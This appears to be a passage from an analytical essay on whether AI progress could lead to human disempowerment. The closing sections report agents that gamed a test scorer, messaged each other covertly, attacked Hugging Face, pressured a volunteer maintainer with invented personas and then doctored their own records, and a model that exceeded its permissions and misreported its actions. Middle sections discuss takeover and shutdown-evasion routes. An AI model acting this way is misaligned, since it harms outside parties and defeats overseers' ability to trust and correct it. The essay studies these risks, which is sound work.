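A rising line on such a chart is hard to interpret because no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of extra capability, in the way that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Claims that progress is exponential, or has stalled, therefore depend partly on the scale. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks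 of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in the earlier part of METR's trend was thus easier to achieve than it looks on the chart.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

AI research is cognitive work, so AI that can do cognitive work can help to make better AI. The argument for an intelligence explosion treats this as a loop:

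1. AI systems become about as good as human researchers at improving AI.
2. Developers put large numbers of these systems to work on AI research.
3. The research produces more capable systems.
4. The new systems do research faster, so the next improvement takes less time.
5. The cycle repeats, with each round shorter than the last, until AI is far more capable than any person.

If this is right, superintelligence could follow human-level AI within a few years, and trends from before the loop began would be a poor guide to when. Most of the dispute is over step 4. New systems may well do research faster, but the easy discoveries come first, so the next improvement may also need more research. If each generation works s times as fast as the last, and the next generation takes d times as much work, then:

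time for the next generation = time for the last one × d / s

Suppose the first generation of AI takes twelve months to develop and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes 50% more work than the last, the next two take nine months and just under seven. An endless series of generations would fit into four years, though physical limits would end it sooner. If the work triples each time, the first three generations take twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI increases the speed of research faster than the work grows.

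Bottlenecks are another obstacle. Training runs take weeks, factories take years to build, and people still make many of the decisions. If half of research work stayed at its old speed, doing the other half instantly would only double the pace. If intelligence is not a single quantity, a system could also become much better at writing code without getting any better at choosing which experiments to run.

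### What the laboratories' records show

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

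Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that figure was. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Its estimate was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic gave in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

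Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

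The published numbers also depend on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. It also suggests that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

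Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. The polls do not necessarily conflict with METR's estimate. If AI made 55 per cent of the company's research work go 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would about double.

A doubling of pace is a large effect, but it is not yet an explosion. One year of data cannot show whether it is a single jump to a faster steady rate or the start of a loop. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but said that it was not confident and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times. It thinks Anthropic may have been slow to notice the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk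 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has published more detailed but less dramatic results. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

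According to OpenAI staff cited in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), people also supplied most of the important ideas behind the company's recent models, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. The article reports that agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Yet leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agents' working time has thus grown elevenfold, while the pace of improvement has so far risen by perhaps a sixth. Larger gains may come later, because research takes months to reach a finished model.

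Naam regards the laboratories' own records as better evidence than benchmarks. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates based on the ECI are more than thirty times higher. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding on training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

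If real-world horizons doubled every four months, even a hundredfold gap would close in a little over two years, so a gap of this size would not cause a long delay. Naam's more important claim is that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October. That is only a few months of data, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they give agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder tasks, success rates will understate the progress.

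### Forecasts and the case for a plateau

Forecasters often mean different things by the arrival of advanced AI. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Naam, the scenario has AI completing software tasks that take people months by now, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes Todd, says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI, in which AI drives its own development) less than a year away. It also acknowledges that the estimates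 could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

These are forecasts about software and AI research, which are narrower than AGI. A system could automate the work of an AI laboratory and still be bad at running a business or negotiating a treaty. Getting from there to AGI quickly would take something like the intelligence explosion, or steady progress in fields where success is harder to check. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar criticism of how people interpreted METR's original trend. Many readers had taken it to mean that AGI, meaning AI that could replace most workers or at least most remote workers, would come within five years. The article argued that the trend revealed little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's data have since shown faster growth, which weakens the second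 claim but not the first.

Marcus gives the most sceptical date, guessing in 2023 that AGI was perhaps fifty years away. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from adding conventional software, such as tools that run and check code, to language models rather than from making the models bigger. This would explain why progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and would be a reason to expect slower progress elsewhere.

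In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They note that the large gains of 2025 came mostly from better techniques rather than bigger training runs. They think this suggests that developers have more techniques to find, and that continued improvement is more likely than a plateau. Their argument is good evidence against the idea that progress will end when scaling does. It is weaker evidence that the new techniques will work on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and the poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that they do not yet work well there. A plateau in judgement alone would matter a great deal, because choosing what to investigate is the part of research that people at OpenAI still mostly do themselves.

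In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible for AI progress through 2030: it could slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. The newer evidence has made a slowdown or halt less likely in software, but it does not support a confident prediction of when AGI will arrive.

### Capability without aims

None of these measurements supports the harm claim. A time horizon measures whether a system can finish assigned tasks, so an obedient system and one waiting for a chance to seize power could have the same score. The same is true of the ECI and of the speed of research at Anthropic.

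METR's procedure removes some evidence that might bear on the harm claim. Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR has reviewers look for such runs and correct the scores, because it wants to measure what the model can do, but someone worried about misalignment may find the cheating more interesting than the scores.

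## Whether powerful AI would disempower people

Defenders of the harm claim have to explain why powerful AI would act against people and why people would fail to stop it. They usually start from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

### What orthogonality rules out

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). This challenges the hope that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to treat it well. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could care about nothing except winning at the board game Go, and greater intelligence would only make it better at winning.

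But the thesis is only about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as a harmful one, and gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Similarly, knowing that a four-digit lock can have any of 10,000 codes does not help anyone work out how many owners choose 1234. To show that harmful goals are likely, someone has to look at how AI systems get their goals, or argue that nearly all goals are dangerous in a powerful enough system.

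The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is that the orthogonality thesis is true. The first premise relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to question one's own goals. The second relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion does not follow from them. Their paper is one of the few scholarly criticisms that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions, as critics have mostly argued their case in the media.

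Suppose a machine has the goal of winning at Go and is intelligent enough to be dangerous. It can work out that it could bribe its opponent, and that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that an AI could consider this, even agree, and carry on as before, because the thesis is about goals rather than beliefs. A con man may understand perfectly well how much his victims suffer and still cheat them. Taking control may also require no more than instrumental intelligence, since planning, persuasion and engineering are all ways of finding means to an end. And people, who have general intelligence, have devoted their lives to goals as different as proving theorems and committing genocide.

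These replies seem to answer the objection that the argument is invalid, but they do not show whether a system that can reflect on its goals would tend to revise them, or in which direction.

### Three versions of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would pursue many of the same means, is meant to show that harm is likely and not just possible. Bostrom's examples of these means include self-preservation, resources, better cognitive abilities, and keeping one's present goals, which he calls goal-content integrity. A machine built to win at Go would win fewer games if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

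Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

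Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as following from Goal Realization, but Thorstad disagrees. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim. Like most people, he hopes to be paid every month, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

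This is a more precise form of Svarc's objection that wanting some power is different from wanting as much as possible. But Thorstad's example works only because he has those other values. An agent that cared only about money, and ran no risk of getting caught, would rob the bank. How far a system would go in pursuit of power therefore depends on what else it values, and we can't infer that from instrumental convergence.

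### How a system could end up with the wrong goals

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals by rewarding some behaviour during training, rather than writing the goals in line by line. This can go wrong in two well-known ways.

Reward mis-specification happens when developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for keeping the number of dry-looking tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering the plants.

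Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right, because a system may learn a different goal that works just as well in training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

These agents are misaligned, but misalignment can be trivial, as in Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if a system treated human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or valued something so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the disempowerment, which he calls rapid swamping.

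The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a case this severe, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and within weeks it has given every living person tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad thinks such a disaster is plausible only if developers have to give the system its goal as a crude formula. Language models understand much of what people leave unsaid. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives. He also expects misgeneralization to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations, and he points out that many of the known examples come from very simple systems.

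GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model understood the request, and it weakens the old worry that a powerful AI would take its instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do, because understanding ethics doesn't guarantee acting ethically. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would have a reason to hide it. The behavior of AI agents with real tools and a task to finish is better evidence than their answers about imaginary cases.

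### What the power-seeking theorem proves

If nobody knows which goals training will produce, researchers can still study which actions would serve most possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about this in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on, moving freely among three rooms and remaining in any of them. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states (shutdown and the three rooms). A patient agent, which cares mostly about the long run, will head for whichever state has the reward of 3. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 cases and one of the rooms in the other 18. Three-quarters of the possible reward assignments therefore favour staying on, and with ninety-nine rooms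 the share would be 99 per cent.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1.5, the average reward, because the agent has nowhere else to go. Each room has a power of 2.75, because from there the agent can choose the best of three.

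The theorem extends this to much larger models. Suppose one choice leads to every pattern of futures that a second choice does, and perhaps more, and that no third choice leads to either set of futures. Then at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that the best plans for very patient agents tend to involve accumulating resources at other agents' expense.

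Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One reason is that the theorem is mainly about shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not simply turn off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it would not explain why the system was trying to do so. "Power" here also means only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save them. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

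In a second objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the example with Dreamland, a set of a hundred connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. There are now 103 states, and under about 97 per cent of reward assignments the agent does best by going to Dreamland. If counting assignments predicts behaviour, developers can make most agents harmless just by adding a Dreamland. A clever agent might see that the hundred states are much alike and value them alike, but then the number of states does not predict what agents will do, so the small number of shutdown states is no reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

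His third objection is that training does not shuffle rewards at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he shuffled those values at random, half of the possible shuffles would favour robbery. If he added blackmail and murder to the list, each with its own large negative value, three-quarters would favour a crime. But he would be no more likely to hurt her, because neither his upbringing nor his character assigns values at random.

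These objections are convincing against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but training might still favour power-seeking for other reasons. For example, if developers reward a system for finishing long and difficult tasks, it may do better when it keeps running and has spare resources. Later theorems build on the same model, including one by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about trained agents, and Thorstad thinks many of his criticisms apply to them as well.

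### The case for expecting catastrophe

The case for the harm claim does not depend on the theorem. Carlsmith begins by observing that humans have thoroughly changed the planet by thinking and cooperating, and that human brains are far from any physical limit. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Modern computers can run at about two billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Copying software is also far easier than training another expert. If developers build agents that plan much better than people, the effects will probably be large, and it is reasonable to wonder who would control the agents.

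Carlsmith also explains why losing control of such agents would differ from an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be better at planning than they are.

Bostrom's argument, in Swoboda and colleagues' outline of the standard case, explains why developers of powerful AI might be unable to fix early mistakes and learn from them, as engineers usually do. People are bad at specifying exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers would therefore probably find that their system was not doing what they intended, and would try to change its goals or shut it down. But almost any goal, including a mistaken one, gives a system a reason to resist both. If it had by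 then improved itself far beyond human intelligence, it could foresee what they would try and prepare for it.

The most pessimistic well-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who ate enough to survive and have children, but produced people who like sweet things and invented sweeteners with no calories. Training might similarly produce a superintelligence with strange goals that overlapped with the intended ones only during training. Its best way of achieving those goals would probably leave no room for people, who use resources and could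 build a rival system. Developers would also have to succeed on the first system capable of taking over, because they would not survive a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

Thorstad wants a reason to think that AI systems would care so little about people, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer one. They think that caring about people in the right way is a small target and that training is not accurate enough to hit it. The danger also doesn't require every system to care too little. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. If one powerful system in a hundred cared too little about people, that might be enough, unless the other ninety-nine helped to stop it.

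Even if an AI system's goals are not quite what its developers wanted, it is difficult to show that the system would have no use for human survival. The comparison with evolution may make this seem easier to show than it is, because nobody supervised human evolution, whereas developers choose the training data, test the results and train again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about how much of the process people can control, but leaves open whether this control will be good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that it will not be, but their argument about small targets does not seem strong enough to justify near-certainty.

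### Gaps between bad goals and a takeover

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) looks for gaps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Many of the gaps it finds concern quantity. The argument identifies a pressure towards disaster but includes no estimate of how strong that pressure is, or how strong it would have to be to cause a disaster.

One gap in the argument concerns what it means for AI to have goals. The argument works best for a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on a single consistent measure of value, because it has a reason to control anything that could raise the score. Many things push towards an outcome without being utility maximisers, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees. A more sophisticated system might also open the windows, and a utility maximiser might build a mining empire to pay for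 better heating. Businesses may not want AI that goes that far, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

In one of Grace's scenarios for how things might go well, customers mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a prompt into a picture, and few want systems that pursue goals in the world. That now looks less likely, because AI companies already use agents for research tasks that would take a person several hours. But an agent that works on an assigned task for an afternoon is not necessarily a maximiser, so the rest of her point still holds.

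Another gap is how close an AI system's values have to be to human ones. People disagree about values and mostly live with the results, so some differences must be tolerable. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. In his example, if a system had every human value except a dislike of boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write down values from memory, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. AI systems that learn faces from many photographs almost never leave out the nose.

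The comparison shows that AI can learn what people value, but not that it would adopt those values. Grace accepts part of this worry. A system that understood its situation might pretend to share its developers' values until they released it, while its real values could be almost anything.

Even a system with bad goals might not find a takeover worthwhile. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money for better coaching. Similarly, a system has little reason to take over the world unless its goals reach far into the future, and businesses rarely plan a hundred years ahead. A takeover would also be difficult. Grace says that ruling the universe would probably help her to find romance, but it would take such an absurd amount of effort that she never considers it. An AI system might find a takeover easier, especially if it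 could survive without human civilisation. Nobody knows whether it would be easy enough to become the best plan for achieving ordinary goals.

Grace also rewrites the argument with "corporations" in place of "AI systems". Corporations pursue goals that do not quite match everyone else's, seek power and can do things that no individual can. The argument then seems to imply that corporations will destroy humanity, which few people believe. If corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or consistent enough, anyone making the argument about AI should say so explicitly. Carlsmith makes a similar point, noting that human organisations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values, while organisations made up entirely of machines would not be.

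Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her list of gaps seems to support this conclusion. Some of the gaps could be resolved in ways that make AI dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case holds only if nearly all of them are.

### From seeking power to gaining it

An AI system that tried to take control might fail. Grace doubts that being cleverer than any individual would be enough, because individual intelligence is not the main source of human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might therefore have to work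 through the economy like everyone else, and its owners would keep its wages.

This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman machine, but it is less reassuring about large numbers of them. Grace credits human success to people's ability to absorb recorded knowledge and coordinate with one another, and she thinks AI systems would probably be better at both.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (Noema, July 2023), rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, and many of their victims were probably cleverer than plants. When one species does wipe out another, it does so by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming the other, or altering the other's environment.

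Richards and colleagues argue that AI cannot currently do any of these things. It depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve humanity, as people have a reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider, as would a decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

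Swoboda and colleagues examine five checkpoints of this kind, and find four of them unconvincing because they come after superintelligence already exists:

| Checkpoint | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build superintelligence | People might not recognise the danger in time, or rival developers might not cooperate |
| Keeping control of the resources it needs | It could make money on financial markets and influence people with persuasive or fake content |
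| Stopping short of a fully automated economy | It could manipulate the economic and technical systems that already exist |
| Denying it weapons of mass destruction | It could hack into military networks |
| Shutting it down | It could keep copies elsewhere, or make itself so important to power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos |

They think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build powerful AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". But AI systems have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 suggests that the problem remains.

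Swoboda and colleagues are persuasive about shutdown and hacking, but they give their superintelligence many of its abilities by definition. An AI system could be better than people at every cognitive task and still have no machines to repair a power station. Richards and colleagues admit that such a system might persuade people to build things for it, and suggest preparing people to resist manipulation, much as employers train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That defence seems weak against a far superior persuader. Even so, a system that relied on human workers, willing or deceived, would need to keep many of them alive.

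Dependence of this kind protects people's lives better than it protects their freedom. A dictator who needs farmers has a reason to feed them but not to let them vote. An AI system that needs human workers could likewise take good care of them while permanently disempowering humanity. Checkpoints are more useful against systems that people can still understand and switch off, so they offer more protection if AI improves gradually than if it improves suddenly.

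### From power to extinction

In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

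Nuclear war fitted the hypothesis. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if AI launched them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's usable farmland. The team thought some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

Disease was more worrying, because the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, since a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

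Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. AI would have to arrange the production of this much gas without international monitors stopping it.

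The RAND team found two routes it could not rule out, although both would be extremely difficult and neither could happen by accident. According to Scientific American, AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The last requirement supports Richards and colleagues' argument, because an AI system that still needed human technicians would stop working before it could cause extinction.

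The study covers only known threats, and a superintelligence might invent others. It also counts only human extinction, which is a more extreme outcome than the harm claim requires. Governments usually surrender long before most of their people are dead. To disempower humanity permanently, AI would still need to control important physical systems, and would probably need human helpers. But it would not need to have the goal of killing anyone, and it could leave people alive to run the power stations.

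## What the behaviour of today's systems shows about harm

The arguments for the harm claim are mostly about systems that nobody has built. Existing systems misbehave too, and in 2026 several of them attacked real organisations. Their behaviour bears on four claims that the usual story of catastrophe depends on:

- AI systems come to pursue goals that nobody intended.
- Developers fail to notice in time.
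- The systems do real damage.
- As systems become more capable, the damage would grow into a catastrophe.

Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to the others. For example, a developer might notice an unintended goal within minutes, and a costly accident might fall far short of a catastrophe.

In 2023 only the first claim had much evidence. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found many examples of reward mis-specification and related failures. An agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. A healthcare screening program from 2019 estimated patients' needs from the cost of their care. It rated Black patients as healthier than they were, because the health system spends less on them. But Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking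 power.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to get a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

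The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that an agent cannot break into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the intended way, which means many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the published description of the test, and believed an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. So they set out to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

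They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for answers online. The two accounts are compatible. When METR analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. However, an AI system classified the agents, and METR had no time to check its work closely.

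### Were the goals unintended?

OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, but that alone does not show misalignment, because a system can also do something unwanted when it misunderstands its instructions. These agents mostly understood their instructions, which allowed only one way of getting the flag, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One of them continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

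Training seems to have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and for the code that graded them. Training then reinforced the habit. In one case, an agent told to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. This is the same kind of failure as that of the agent with a bucket over its head, but in a much more capable system.

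The messages may have a different origin. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes that the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, this is a less trivial case of goal misgeneralization than collecting keys.

The agents also did things that pursuing their own scores does not explain. Some deliberately wrecked their chances of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent hesitated because it had most of its budget left, then reasoned that its own prospects were poor anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Two-thirds of the 100 agents that METR analysed showed a general interest in passwords or shared computing resources, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Hadshar's finding that there were no public examples of power-seeking is therefore out of date, if collecting other people's passwords for a few days to cheat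 in a test counts as seeking power.

A second case came from AISI in the UK later in the same month. It set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and some of them went after people and organisations outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the totals, from which the averages follow:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
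| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 0.16 |

The averages are a little misleading, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent following one plan. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people, and AISI is unsure when it knew that it was dealing with real people. This makes the case weaker evidence of an unintended goal than the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents knowingly broke a rule. Because of a mistake in their instructions, some of the agents in the UK tests also wrongly believed that they had no legitimate way to succeed, though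 others misbehaved even with everything they needed.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking first, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The press accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal report and give no scores, so they don't show how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

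Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Customers want agents that push through obstacles, but training for this seems to make it harder to keep them within their limits. This is some support for Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that would not seek power.

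### Did developers miss the problem?

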